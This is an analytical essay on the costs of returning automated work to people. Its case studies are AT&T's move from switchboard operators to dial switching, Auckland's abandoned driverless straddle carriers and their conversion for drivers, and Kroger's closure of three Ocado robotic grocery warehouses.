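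Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) dates the first commercial automatic exchange to 1892, in La Porte, Indiana. By 1902 there were 54 automatic exchanges, and companies independent of AT&T ran 53 of them. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Bell's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did not close until June 1978. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, reports that a hand-operated switchboard outside the Bell System, near Fresno, lasted until 1991.

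### What operators did besides connecting calls

In a city with several exchanges, a local call between two of them took two operators. An "A" operator answered the caller and chose a free line to the right exchange, where a "B" operator connected that line to the person called (Bell Laboratories, 1930). At busy times an "A" operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also monitored and timed the calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators looked up numbers, put through long-distance calls and helped callers who had a wrong number or a bad line.

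AT&T had designed nearly everything else around the women who worked as operators. Telephones had no dial because callers spoke the number. In large cities a number began with the name of an exchange, which was easy to say but impossible to dial. Prices, which regulators had to approve, reflected operators' wages, the company's main variable cost. Feigenbaum and Gross map the company's activities and find that switching had the most links to other activities.

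AT&T therefore had to change most of the items on that map to automate switching. Feigenbaum and Gross do not ask whether AT&T could have gone back to operators, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each item worked.

| What AT&T rebuilt | The change | Could operators have used it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Sets with a dial | Yes, callers still used them to reach long-distance operators |
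| Numbers and directories | Letters on the dial stood for the exchange name | Yes, callers could still say the name |
| Exchange equipment | Automatic switches and new wiring in place of switchboards | No |
| Buildings | Extensions or new buildings at some exchanges | Yes, after refitting |
| Billing and call monitoring | Other staff took over the "A" operator's tasks | Only with new routines |
| Accounts and prices | Capital costs in place of wages | Only with regulators' approval |
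| Customers' habits | People learned to dial their own calls | Probably, though some would have objected |
| Staff roles | Fewer operators, more mechanics and engineers | Only after a great deal of hiring |

Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without the lettered dial, a small invention. It let callers dial the first letters of an exchange's name, so AT&T could keep the names. It also kept the numbers usable by people, though that was not its purpose.

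### How the routines changed

Preparing one exchange usually took two to three years. The final step took a few minutes, typically at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires out of the manual switchboard and connected them to the automatic equipment.

AT&T needed much longer to learn how to convert exchanges well. In 1904 its engineers studied automatic exchanges that independent companies were running, and it later acquired some of those companies. It ran its own trials and had to win over sceptical managers at its regional companies, who decided when each exchange would convert. Eventually it had a standard sequence in which a regional company installed the equipment, handed out telephones and directories, used demonstrations and newspaper notices to teach customers to dial, and hired temporary operators to work until the night of the change.

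Few of these changes were recorded in figures, so Feigenbaum and Gross looked for evidence of them in the workforce. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records, and found 688 cities that had converted by 1940. They matched the conversion dates to complete census returns from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted in time for the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare employment before and after the change with employment in cities that still had manual service.

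After a conversion, the number of women working as operators fell by about 36 percent (0.44 in logarithms), though Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall as nearly 50 percent. The number of electrical engineers rose by about 14 percent and of female clerks by about 11 percent, while the number of electricians fell by 10 percent. The number of managers rose slightly, and they had far fewer people to supervise. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024), a companion paper on the labour market, reports a larger fall of 50 to 80 percent among operators aged 16 to 25. The remaining operators tended to be older and handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which took more experience.

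These estimates are good evidence that the organisation changed along with the switches. They cannot show that every change was necessary.

### How assets built for operators delayed the machines

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why AT&T couldn't just replace operators with switches. In the model, a company has several activities. Each involves its own task and a task shared by all of them, in this case switching. Automating either task lowers an activity's running cost by *α*/2. The cost is also lower by *β* if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic.

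| | Running cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Everything manual | 1 − *β* |
| Only switching automatic | 1 − *α*/2 |
| Everything automatic | 1 − *α* − *β* |

If *β* is greater than *α*/2, automating only the switching raises running costs, so it would lose money even if the machines were free. This is Milgrom and Roberts's argument about assets that fit each other, applied to a single central task. To gain from automation, the company has to convert everything, which is profitable only if *α* is large enough to cover the whole expense.

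The model fits the first 30 years, from Strowger's invention to Norfolk, but the machines were also poor for much of that time. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s did not save much money or improve service, and automatic switches took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. AT&T had reason to wait both because its assets were unsuitable and because the machines were not ready, and the evidence does not show how many years of the delay each accounts for.

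Some other explanations are weaker. Hold-up by a supplier cannot have been the cause, because AT&T owned Western Electric, which made its equipment. Common ownership is Williamson's remedy for hold-up, and the change still took decades. Regulation doesn't explain much either, since the rules on AT&T's profits rewarded investment in equipment. The change was about as slow in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991.

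After 1919, the main cause of delay was the size of the local market. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in big cities, while small towns had little to gain from automatic switching. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th.

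This explanation fits AT&T better than the independents, which put some of the earliest automatic switches in small rural exchanges. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, one reason was that even the smallest exchange needed three operators to cover a full day, while an automatic one needed none. Size was therefore not the only thing that made a switch worth buying. Still, assets fitted to human operators can account for at most about three of the nine decades of delay.

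### How many operators a return would have needed

Once an exchange had converted, its equipment and routines suited machines, and going back to manual service would have required a new workforce. According to the Bureau, 118,470 Bell operators handled 1,261 million calls a month in 1921, or 10,641 each, when under 3 percent of Bell telephones had dials. Dividing later monthly call volumes by 10,641 gives an estimate of how many operators manual service would have needed.

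The Bureau did this for the Bell companies in 1930. The same method works for the whole industry in 1937, when the census of electrical industries recorded 33.6 billion calls. The operator count closest in time is from the 1940 census.

| | Bell companies, 1930 | Whole industry, 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per month | 2,271 million | 2,802 million |
| Calls per operator per month, 1921 | 10,641 | 10,641 |
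| **Operators needed** | **213,400** | **263,300** |
| Operators employed | 143,979 | 152,700 |
| **Extra operators** | **69,421** | **110,600** |

A full return to manual switching in the late 1930s would thus have needed about 110,000 more operators, an increase of roughly 70 percent. The figure could be lower because manual work had become more efficient. Operators had stopped repeating every number back to the caller, which let them handle about 10 percent more local calls at peak times, and a quicker way of passing calls between exchanges added about 7 percent. If both gains applied to every call, the number of extra operators needed would fall to about 71,000. Long-distance calls would raise the figure, because they took more of an operator's time and had become more common.

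The increase would have been steeper at an exchange that had fully converted. One such exchange in the Bureau's sample had 288 operators in 1925 and 124 in 1930, after switching to dial. Calls had risen by 20 percent in the meantime, so manual service would have required 345 operators, nearly three times as many as the exchange had in 1930.

Recruiting on this scale would have been hard but possible. AT&T mostly hired young, white, American-born women. About three million such women aged 16 to 25 had jobs in 1940, and the extra 110,000 would have been under 4 percent of them. Turnover would have been a bigger difficulty. AT&T's memos mention rates of up to 40 percent a year, at which a workforce of 263,000 would have needed as many as 105,000 recruits every year.

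The skill still existed. Besides the operators still in the telephone industry, 41,000 worked at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices in 1940. Experienced operators could have trained the recruits, though many of the women who lost their jobs were no longer available. In one survey of 78 displaced operators, only 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later.

AT&T would have had more trouble restoring the equipment for manual service. Operators can't connect calls without switchboards, and each conversion had disconnected the old ones. That design decision was the biggest factor in the cost of going back. If AT&T had kept the manual boards wired up as a reserve, it could have gone back mainly by hiring operators, but it would have had to pay for space and maintenance it hoped never to need. Without that reserve, going back would probably have taken years of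 preparation at each exchange, as the original conversion had.

### Why nobody went back

AT&T may have kept its machines because they were cheaper or because the assets around them no longer suited people. Feigenbaum and Gross's model can separate these two reasons if it is run in reverse, which they do not do. Starting from full automation, returning to manual work everywhere raises each activity's running cost by *α*, the machines' cost advantage. Returning to operators for switching alone raises it by *α*/2 + *β*, because the company also loses the benefit of matching methods. Both changes would also incur a conversion cost, which the model does not include, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate neither *α* nor *β*.

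There is strong evidence that the machines were cheaper to run. The Bureau calculated that the Bell companies in 1930 employed 69,421 fewer operators than they would have needed at 1921 productivity, and only 2,764 more people to install and maintain exchange equipment, a saving of 25 operators for each extra technician. Better manual methods account for some of the saving, but even a much smaller ratio would have favoured the machines, whose purchase price was by then a sunk cost.

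The Depression was the closest thing to a test of whether companies would keep the machines if labour became plentiful. Calls fell between 1927 and 1932, and the companies had more operators than they could use. One exchange in the Bureau's sample still converted fully to dial after the slump began, and it kept 310 operators, many of them part-time, when the usual ratio implied about 220. But the company had probably committed to the equipment before the slump, and the machines would still have been cheaper to run, so this case does not isolate the effect of the surrounding assets.

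A researcher could measure that effect only at an exchange where operators had become cheaper than the machines and the company kept the machines anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross report no such case, nor any exchange that returned to manual service, but they were searching newspapers for conversions to dial and could have missed a small town that went back. The machines' lower running costs are enough to explain why AT&T never returned to operators. The missing switchboards and lost routines would have made a return slower and more expensive, but there is no sign that AT&T ever wanted one.

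## Auckland's container terminal: driverless machines converted for drivers

Ports of Auckland, the company that runs New Zealand's main import port, spent six years trying to automate part of its container terminal. It gave up in June 2022 and then paid to fit drivers' cabs to 27 machines it had bought to run without drivers. AT&T, by contrast, never had to make its automatic switches usable by operators. Enough prices are public to estimate how much of the Auckland project people could still use and what the conversion cost.

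### What the port tried to automate

A straddle carrier is a tall steel frame on wheels that drives over a container, lifts it between its legs and sets it down somewhere else. At Auckland these machines carry containers between the ship cranes and the storage yard, stack them, and load them onto trucks. The port's older carriers had a driver in a cab and stacked containers three high.

The port wanted more capacity but couldn't expand its site, because its plans to build further into the harbour had met public opposition and failed in court. In 2016 it decided to buy 27 automated carriers from the Finnish equipment maker Konecranes that could stack containers four high. They would work in the yard and load trucks, while drivers kept the more complicated work beneath the ship cranes. The port expected its annual capacity to rise from 900,000 standard 20-foot containers (TEU) to as much as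 1.7 million, and it planned to cut about 50 stevedores' jobs.

According to Konecranes, the order also included software to direct the fleet, a radio navigation system, a fence control system, and upgrades to 21 older carriers so that drivers could work beside the new ones. The port also built a new wharf, installed three cranes, strengthened the paving to bear the heavier carriers, and laid 24 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

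The terminal's automation was fairly traditional. The carriers found their position by radio and took orders from a central program, apparently without learning from data as today's AI systems do. They resemble AI in that software took over a driver's steering and judgement, and its makers could not get it to work reliably in a busy yard. The carriers also needed special masts and fences. A vehicle that recognises its surroundings through cameras would need less equipment on the site, so its owner would have less to write off if it gave up the automation.

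### Delays, accidents and the decision to stop

*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) gives the fullest account of the project. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which had supplied the local union with arguments against automation, commissioned the report, so the report's judgements need more caution than its dates and its quotations from the port's documents.

The port had no spare land, so it had to rebuild the terminal while using it. Construction cut the terminal's capacity by about 20 percent in 2018, and the port postponed the launch from late 2019 to 2020 to avoid another congested peak season. New Zealand then closed its border because of Covid-19, which made it hard to bring in specialists.

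The automated carriers went into service in June 2020 and handled their first ships in September. Port Technology, a trade publication, reported that Konecranes was calling the project a success. In November the port suspended the carriers twice, first for an urgent software fix and then because one of them failed to make a turn, toppled over a concrete barrier and hit a container. In June 2021 a software fault sent another carrier out of control, and its load struck other containers. Nobody was hurt, but the port took the carriers out of service again and returned to testing, with March 2022 as the new date for full automation.

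The carriers were also slow. In a video the port posted in 2019, they made four moves in the time manual carriers took to make twelve. Between the launch and March 2021, the automated area, about a third of the terminal, handled fewer than a tenth of the containers.

By June 2022 the port had a largely new board and a new chief executive, Roger Gray. Newstalk ZB reports that two independent assessments had found the system needed a lot more money and time, though neither could determine how much. The board ended the project. Gray said in Radio New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022) that the port had rejected only this project and would look at automation again in a couple of years.

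Drivers were still moving over 90 percent of the containers, so the port was closer to cancelling a move to automation than to reversing one. Its experience is good evidence about the cost of converting equipment, but weaker evidence about recovering lost routines, because most of the terminal had kept its routines.

### What people could still use

| Asset | Use after the project ended | Cost of making it usable |
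|---|---|---|
| New wharf, cranes, paving, truck-loading area and power for refrigerated containers | Same as before | None reported |
| 27 automated carriers | Same work, with a driver | About NZ$16 million |
| Automation software and guidance system | None | Not applicable |

The software and guidance system accounted for most of the write-off, which the port first estimated at about NZ$65 million. Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland posts loss following scrapped automation works* gives the final figure as NZ$63.1 million, or US$38.7 million. Gray described the write-off as "an accounting transaction", since the port had already spent the money. For the same reason, it is not part of the cost of returning to human operation.

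Fox (2022), in *Auckland Council's 'mistaken' belief in its commercial expertise*, reports that the port had spent NZ$330 million on the whole terminal programme by October 2021, and that the carriers had cost NZ$70 million. If the write-off included none of the carriers' cost, about 19 percent of the money went on things that were useless without automation, 21 percent on carriers that needed conversion, and the remaining 60 percent, nearly NZ$200 million, on things that people could use unchanged. The split is approximate because the write-off came eight months after the NZ$330 million figure.

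It also makes the project look more successful than it was. The wharf and cranes kept their value because they had little to do with automation and are useful to any container terminal. The port kept almost none of the value of the software and guidance system, which existed only to replace drivers.

### What it cost to convert the carriers

In 2023 Gray told the NZ Herald that converting the 27 carriers would cost about NZ$16 million. Konecranes was converting one in Europe to prove the design, and converting the rest would take 18 months once the port had approved that design. The port had also bought five new manual carriers for about NZ$8 million.

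| | Total | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated carriers, as first bought | NZ$70 million | 27 | NZ$2.6 million |
| Conversion for drivers | NZ$16 million | 27 | NZ$0.6 million |
| New manual carriers | NZ$8 million | 5 | NZ$1.6 million |

Converting a machine therefore cost a little over a third as much as buying a new manual carrier. The port had paid NZ$3.2 million in total for each converted machine, twice the price of a new manual carrier, but NZ$2.6 million of that was already sunk by 2023.

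The new and converted carriers may not be equivalent. The converted carriers stack four high, and the NZ Herald says the new ones do too. But PortNews' *Ports of Auckland order more Konecranes Noell straddle carriers* (2022) describes five manual carriers, apparently the same ones, that can lift a container over only two others, so they stack three high. Their model number also differs from that of the automated carriers. If PortNews is right, the converted machines are taller than the new ones the port bought for NZ$1.6 million each, and the conversion was an even better deal than the table suggests. PortNews also says the port ordered the five in December 2021, six months before it abandoned automation, to replace worn-out manual machines. The NZ$8 million is therefore a useful price comparison but not strictly a cost of returning to drivers.

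These prices give a rough measure of specificity. A new manual carrier cost NZ$1.6 million and converting an automated one cost NZ$0.6 million, so once the port went back to drivers, an unconverted automated carrier was worth about NZ$1 million to it. Leaving aside wear, that was a loss of about 60 percent from the original price of NZ$2.6 million, although the conversion cost only 23 percent of that price.

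Selling the automated carriers and buying new manual ones would have been cheaper than conversion only if the automated carriers had sold for more than about NZ$1 million each, or 39 percent of what the port had paid. The aerospace equipment that Ramey and Shapiro tracked sold for 28 percent of replacement cost on average, so conversion was probably the better choice.

The port gave the conversion work to Konecranes, which had supplied the machines. Konecranes could have tried to overcharge, since few other firms would know the machines as well. But the port could have bought new carriers instead, perhaps from another maker, which limited what Konecranes could charge. There is no sign that it tried to exploit its advantage.

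The conversion was fairly cheap because Konecranes had built the carriers as automated versions of a standard model. Gray said from the start that they could be fitted with a driver's cab. Vehicles designed with no provision for manual controls, such as some robotaxis, are harder to convert.

Crisp (2025), in *Port of Auckland beats expectations*, reports that the port completed all 27 conversions in the year to June 2025 and that the machines were in service. This fits the 18-month plan, which would have ended around March 2025. Crisp gives no final cost, so NZ$16 million remains an estimate. After its decision, the port waited up to three years for all 27 machines to return to service, including the time it took to agree on a design and test it. The wait mattered because the 27 would make up most of the final fleet, which Gray expected to be only 35 to 40 carriers.

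### Losing the workers too early

The port began to shrink its workforce before the machines could do the work. The NZ Herald describes layoffs in anticipation of automation. Haworth and Smith put more weight on a hiring freeze, under which the port did not replace people who left, and on the threat of redundancy, which encouraged others to leave. They also report that managers put less effort into training new staff because they did not expect to need them for long.

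In November 2020 the port's management admitted it was 50 to 80 workers short. By then a surge in consumer demand during the pandemic was filling ports around the world. Other New Zealand ports had delays too, but at Auckland some ships waited up to 22 days for a berth, shipping lines added congestion charges, and many vessels went elsewhere. The remaining stevedores worked up to 60 hours a week until the port cut the maximum to 48 in December 2021. The manual part of the yard was usually near or over capacity, while the automated part ran at less than half of its capacity.

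Three workers died in accidents at the port between 2018 and 2022, none of them involving an automated carrier. Haworth and Smith partly blame the project, arguing that managers pushed drivers to work faster to make up for the slow machines. The rate of injuries that kept people off work did triple between 2018 and 2021. However, the first death was in August 2018, two years before the automated carriers handled their first ships, and the bonus scheme that a judge criticised in that case dated from 2012. The port was therefore already unsafe before the project, though the project may have made it worse.

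The port rebuilt its workforce faster than it converted the machines. In late 2022 its chair told Newsroom that it was hiring eight new stevedores a month, as planned, many of them friends and relatives of existing staff. By the time of its 2023 results it had taken on 60 to 70 more people, exceeding the 50 jobs that automation was supposed to cut, and Gray said it was almost fully staffed.

Returning to human operation required the port to hire and train these people, but it did not cause the congestion of 2020 and 2021, which happened while the port was still trying to automate. Most of the damage from losing staff came during that attempt, and the port could have avoided much of it by keeping its stevedores until the carriers had passed their tests.

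### Estimates of the loss

Published figures for the cost of the failure range from NZ$63 million to NZ$1.2 billion, mainly because they count different things. *Off switch pressed on Ports of Auckland automation*, an article on the union's response, includes one of the higher figures, given by Auckland councillor Chris Darby. Haworth and Smith published the highest figure, which came from the economist Timothy Hazledine.

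| Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$63.1 million | The port's accounts | Mainly software and guidance with no further use |
| NZ$330 million | The port's report to the council | The whole terminal programme, including the wharf and cranes |
| Up to NZ$400 million | Unnamed industry experts | The project and associated works |
| Nearly NZ$500 million | Darby | Delays, disruption and lost customers as well |
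| Over NZ$1.2 billion | Hazledine | The write-off, congestion charges and the cost of late goods to the economy |

Gray rejected the NZ$400 million estimate. It is certainly too high as a measure of loss, because it includes things the port still uses. The write-off understates the loss because it leaves out the conversion, the hiring and several years of lost business.

Late goods account for about NZ$1 billion of Hazledine's total. He assumed that goods were five days late on average from November 2020 to April 2022, and that each tonne lost NZ$1 of value per hour of delay. Haworth and Smith put containerised imports at 3.4 million tonnes a year. With that tonnage, the cost of late goods over the 18 months is about NZ$610 million, which brings his total closer to NZ$0.8 billion. Hazledine may have included other cargo.

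Hazledine also attributes the whole delay to automation, with Covid-19 making it worse. Haworth and Smith defend this by noting that other New Zealand ports had smaller problems. That is a good reason to blame the project for part of the delay, but not all of it, since Auckland is the first New Zealand stop for many ships and overseas delays would have reached it first.

Haworth and Smith separately count NZ$160 million in dividends that the council did not receive. Fox reports that the port planned to pay for the project partly by cutting dividends, so adding the NZ$160 million to the capital spending would count some of the money twice.

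The cost of returning to drivers was about NZ$16 million for converting the carriers, a quarter of the write-off, plus the expense of hiring and training 60 to 70 people.

### The independent review

Auckland's mayor, Phil Goff, asked for an independent review, and the port's board appointed Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, to carry it out. According to the NZ Herald, Binns found that the business case was unsatisfactory and that the supplier, a consultant to the port since 2012, had helped set its assumptions. The contract did not adequately guarantee the software's performance, and it left the port with the risk that the software would not work with its other systems. Haworth and Smith add that someone had changed the acceptance tests to make them easier to pass, and that Binns could not find out why.

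A performance guarantee might have made Konecranes pay part of the NZ$63.1 million, but it would not have made the guidance system more useful to a driver. The port was better protected because it had bought carriers that could be fitted with a driver's cab and had kept a manual operation running beside them.

Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, reject the review's conclusions and say the project could have succeeded if not for Covid-19 and the workers' attitude. The port's later results show how much of the original plan depended on removing the driver, though they cannot settle whether the project could have succeeded. The NZ Herald, in a feature the port helped sponsor, says that stacking containers four high instead of three frees up a third more space, and the converted carriers stack four high with drivers. The union had argued from the start that the port could buy manual machines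 of that height.

Traffic has recovered since the return to drivers, though not to the level the port once promised. The port handled 883,516 TEU in the year to June 2025, and NZ Truck & Driver's *Strong volume growth drives record profit for Port of Auckland* (2026) reports that volume rose another 5.5 percent the following year, to about 932,000. The port's record before the automated carriers went into service was 973,722, set in the year to June 2018.

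## Kroger's robotic grocery warehouses

Kroger, the largest supermarket chain in the United States, gave up three robotic warehouses within about ten weeks. People were already filling its online orders in more than 2,400 stores, so Kroger converted nothing, unlike the port of Auckland, which converted its driverless carriers because drivers needed them to do the work. Kroger still recorded a charge of $2.5 billion and paid $350 million to Ocado, the British company that supplied the robots.

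### How an Ocado warehouse works

In an Ocado warehouse, plastic bins of groceries stand in deep stacks, packed side by side in a metal grid with no aisles. Wheeled robots drive along rails on top of the grid, stop above a stack and winch up the top bin. If the bin they need is further down, they first move the ones above it to other stacks. A robot then takes the bin to a picking station, where a person or a robotic arm moves the ordered item into a customer's bag.

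Control software plans the robots' routes to avoid collisions and assigns each bin a storage location. Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites* describes the whole platform as a combination of automation, AI and data science, which makes the platform closer to today's AI than Auckland's carriers were.

Some finished orders go straight out in delivery vans. According to Value the Markets' *Kroger is closing 3 of its e-commerce fulfillment facilities*, large trucks take orders for more distant customers to smaller depots called spokes, where workers transfer them to vans.

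If the robots stopped for good, people could use only some of these parts. The answers below are inferences from how the system works.

| Part | Could people use it without the robots? |
|---|---|
| Storage grid | No, they could not walk through it or reach the lower bins |
| Robots | No |
| Control software | Only the parts that take orders and plan van routes |
| Picking stations | Only if something else brought the bins |
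| Building, cold rooms and loading docks | Yes, after replacing the grid with shelves and aisles |
| Vans and spokes | Yes |

Aisles take up much of the floor in an ordinary warehouse. Ocado's design saves that space by leaving them out, which also makes the grid unusable by human workers. Konecranes could add a cab to a carrier, but no similar addition would let a person work inside the grid.

### From twenty planned sites to eight

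Kroger signed its agreement with Ocado in May 2018. Kroger would provide the buildings, and Ocado would supply the robots and charge for their use. Kroger also bought about 5 percent of Ocado's shares and obtained exclusive American rights to the system.

Kroger planned 20 warehouses. The first opened in Monroe, Ohio, in 2021, and others followed quickly until late 2023, when Kroger paused the rollout to see whether the existing ones met its standards, according to Grocery Dive. Food Trade News' *Kroger Reports E-commerce Uptick Amidst Impairments* (2025) reports that only eight were completed.

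On 18 November 2025 Kroger announced it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses in January: Pleasant Prairie in Wisconsin, Frederick in Maryland and Groveland in Florida. It also cancelled a site planned for Charlotte, North Carolina. Kroger planned to send more orders through its stores and the delivery companies Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats. The programme had begun under Rodney McMullen. As at Auckland, a new leader cut it back, in this case the interim chief executive, Ron Sargent.

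### Why the sites lost money

Robots reduce the labour needed to pick an order by bringing the goods to a worker, who would otherwise walk around a store to collect them. But the warehouse has high fixed costs, and its orders often travel further than orders picked in a store.

Suppose, with invented figures, that robots cut the cost of picking an order from $12 to $4, while the longer drive adds $3. The site then saves $5 per order. If its fixed costs are $400,000 a week, it needs 80,000 orders a week to break even. With 40,000 orders it loses $200,000 a week, even though the robots work perfectly. If the drive adds $6, the site needs 200,000 orders a week, and if it adds $8 or more, the site can't break even at any volume.

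Ocado's charges probably made a shortage of orders more expensive for Kroger. Automated Warehouse, citing Reuters, calls them capacity fees, which normally means the customer pays for the volume a site can handle, even if fewer orders arrive.

The evidence that Kroger's sites had this problem is good but indirect. Kroger said only that the three sites had missed its operational and financial expectations. Supply Chain Dive reports that Kroger would keep using automated sites in markets with denser demand. Pleasant Prairie lies between Chicago and Milwaukee, and Frederick is about 50 miles from both Washington and Baltimore, so plenty of people lived nearby, but probably too few of them were Kroger customers.

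Distance was a clearer problem at the spokes. The Dallas warehouse supplied depots in Austin and San Antonio, roughly 200 and 270 miles away by road, and Groveland supplied one in Miami. Kroger had no supermarkets in these three cities, so it had to win new customers as well as drive a long way to reach them. It closed all three depots in March 2024, only about a year after opening the ones in Austin and Miami.

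Customers also increasingly wanted their groceries the same day. In Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, David Kennerley, said orders delivered within two hours had grown by over 30 percent in a year. A store a few miles away can meet that demand more easily than a regional warehouse, and Sargent said deliveries from stores could take as little as 30 minutes.

### What the charge consisted of

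Kroger first put the charge at $2,585 million in its *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report that American companies file with the securities regulator. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lowered the figure to $2,497 million. Neither report gives a full breakdown, but figures elsewhere in the annual report allow an approximate one.

| Part of the charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases of Ocado's robots | $948 million |
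| Exit payment to Ocado | $104 million to $350 million |
| Advance payments to Ocado | Up to about $330 million |
| Leased buildings | At most $52 million |
| Owned land, buildings and equipment, and other liabilities | About $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion |

Kroger recorded $246 million of the $350 million exit payment as repaying lease debt and the other $104 million as an operating cost. The table gives the payment as a range because the first row may already include the value of the leases that were paid off, in which case adding the $246 million would count it twice.

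The advance payments are also uncertain. Kroger had $201 million of deposits at the start of the financial year and added about $129 million during the year. Some of that money may have moved into the robot leases before the write-down. The limit for leased buildings is the company-wide total for the year, which includes stores.

By this estimate, about 40 to 65 percent of the charge came from the arrangement with Ocado. Most of the rest came from property and equipment that Kroger owned. Kroger's filings do not separate buildings from equipment, so they do not show how much of the loss came from walls and cold rooms that people could have used.

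The $948 million covers more than machines because Kroger treats everything it pays Ocado, including any charges for software and support, as rent for the robots. Kroger wrote these leases down to zero after considering what rent the assets could earn on the market. The robots may still be worth something to Ocado, which can use them for other customers.

### How much concerned the sites that stayed open

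Kroger (2025) attributed its $2.6 billion charge both to closing three automated fulfillment sites and to the poor financial performance of the rest of the network. News reports often present the whole charge alongside the three closures, as Mistry does in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*.

Kroger compared each warehouse's book value with the total cash expected from its use and eventual sale. The expected cash was lower for every warehouse, so the company wrote down not only the three it closed but also the five it kept. The robots in those five stayed in use with a book value of zero.

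The filings do not divide the charge between open and closed sites. If all eight had similar robots, the five open ones would account for about $590 million of the $948 million. Kroger still owed $585 million on its Ocado leases after the exit payment, which is consistent with that estimate, although lease debts and asset values can differ. If the five also had a similar share of the buildings and equipment, around half of the total charge was for warehouses that stayed open.

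Kroger still owed the $585 million for the robots after the write-down removed their value from its accounts.

### What it cost to leave

Most of the $2.5 billion was a sunk cost or a payment Kroger had already committed to make. The main new cost of returning to human operation was the $350 million exit payment.

All of it counts, including the $246 million that repaid lease debt, if the savings from closing the sites include the fees Kroger no longer owes.

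Kroger expected closing the three sites and delivering more from stores to raise its online operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. At a 10 percent cost of capital, spending $350 million is worthwhile if it saves more than $35 million a year, and the expected gain was over ten times that amount. Some of the gain may have come from the write-down, because assets with no book value no longer produce depreciation charges. Even if only a tenth of it were cash, closing the sites would still have been worthwhile.

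The large margin suggests that Kroger could have left earlier. When it paused to examine the results in late 2023, it may have had good reason to wait, since more orders could still have made the sites profitable. By 2025 it had less reason to hope for that.

The other costs were probably smaller. Kroger had no warehouse to convert for its staff. It can also reduce the total by selling or renting out the closed buildings it owns.

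A company that returns to human operation normally has to hire people, but Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B* cites a USA Today report that the closures would lead to over 1,000 layoffs. Robotic warehouses still need many people to pack, repair and drive. Any severance pay for these workers was a cost of leaving and should be counted with the exit payment.

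### Why the return was quick

At the end of January 2026 Kroger had 2,697 supermarkets, and customers could collect online orders from 2,408 of them. These stores already had the staff, shelves and ordering software, so Kroger only had to send them more orders. Auckland, by contrast, waited up to three years for its converted carriers.

Delivery companies supplied much of the extra labour. DoorDash brought Kroger a million orders in its first month. Couriers for DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats serve many other shops, so Kroger could use more of them without recruiting anyone, much as Klarna could with its outside call agencies. Having three delivery companies also limits how much any one of them can raise its price.

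Kroger kept its stores because they sold groceries, not as a reserve in case the robots failed, so maintaining them as a fallback cost almost nothing extra. AT&T would have had to pay for idle switchboards to get the same protection.

However, Kroger's spending on the robots left less money for its stores. Sargent told investors that "we haven't allocated enough capital to growing stores" because so much had gone to projects such as the warehouses. A longer or larger programme might have weakened the stores, the alternative that made it easy for Kroger to leave.

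The alternative also existed only where Kroger had stores. Sargent expected to keep most online customers in those areas, but the company had almost no supermarkets in Florida. Closing Groveland therefore mostly ended the service there instead of returning it to human operation, which is a permanent loss of output in the cost formula.

Kroger reported that adjusted online sales rose 20 percent in the quarter to the end of January 2026. The three warehouses were due to close only in the last month of that quarter, so the figure mostly covers sales from before the closures.

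### Whether either company could hold up the other

Ocado was more exposed at first. Once it had installed a grid and robots in one of Kroger's buildings, removing them would have been expensive, and Kroger could have threatened to go back to filling orders from its stores unless Ocado lowered its fees. Exclusivity increased the risk because Ocado could not offer the next American site to one of Kroger's rivals.

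Several arrangements protected Ocado. Kroger owned shares in Ocado, which gave it a reason not to harm the company. The agreement also provided a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay Ocado on demand. Ocado collected the remaining $152 million from it in mid-2025, months before Kroger announced the closures. Kroger recorded most of that money as prepaid rent and later wrote off what remained of its prepayments. The exit payment also made it expensive for Kroger to carry out a threat to leave.

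Chain Store Age reports that Ocado expected the three closures to reduce its fees by about $50 million in its 2026 financial year. The $350 million payment equals about seven years of those fees, or more than 12 years if future fees are discounted at 10 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the compensation for the closures because the payment also covered the cancelled site in Charlotte, but it also leaves out what Ocado saves by no longer supporting the closed warehouses. Ocado seems to have received reasonable compensation for the sites it lost.

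The payment did not replace the growth Ocado had hoped to get from the 12 warehouses Kroger never completed. Ocado's shares fell 16 percent in London when Kroger announced the closures, according to an Associated Press report that Total Retail cites. The fall came before news of the payment, so it may overstate the damage.

Kroger was exposed too, because its warehouses were specific to Ocado as well as to AI operation. Another company's robots could not simply take over the same grid, so Ocado could have demanded more for repairs, upgrades or extra capacity. Kroger could send the orders to its stores instead, which limited what Ocado could charge, except in Florida, where Kroger's only alternative was to stop serving customers.

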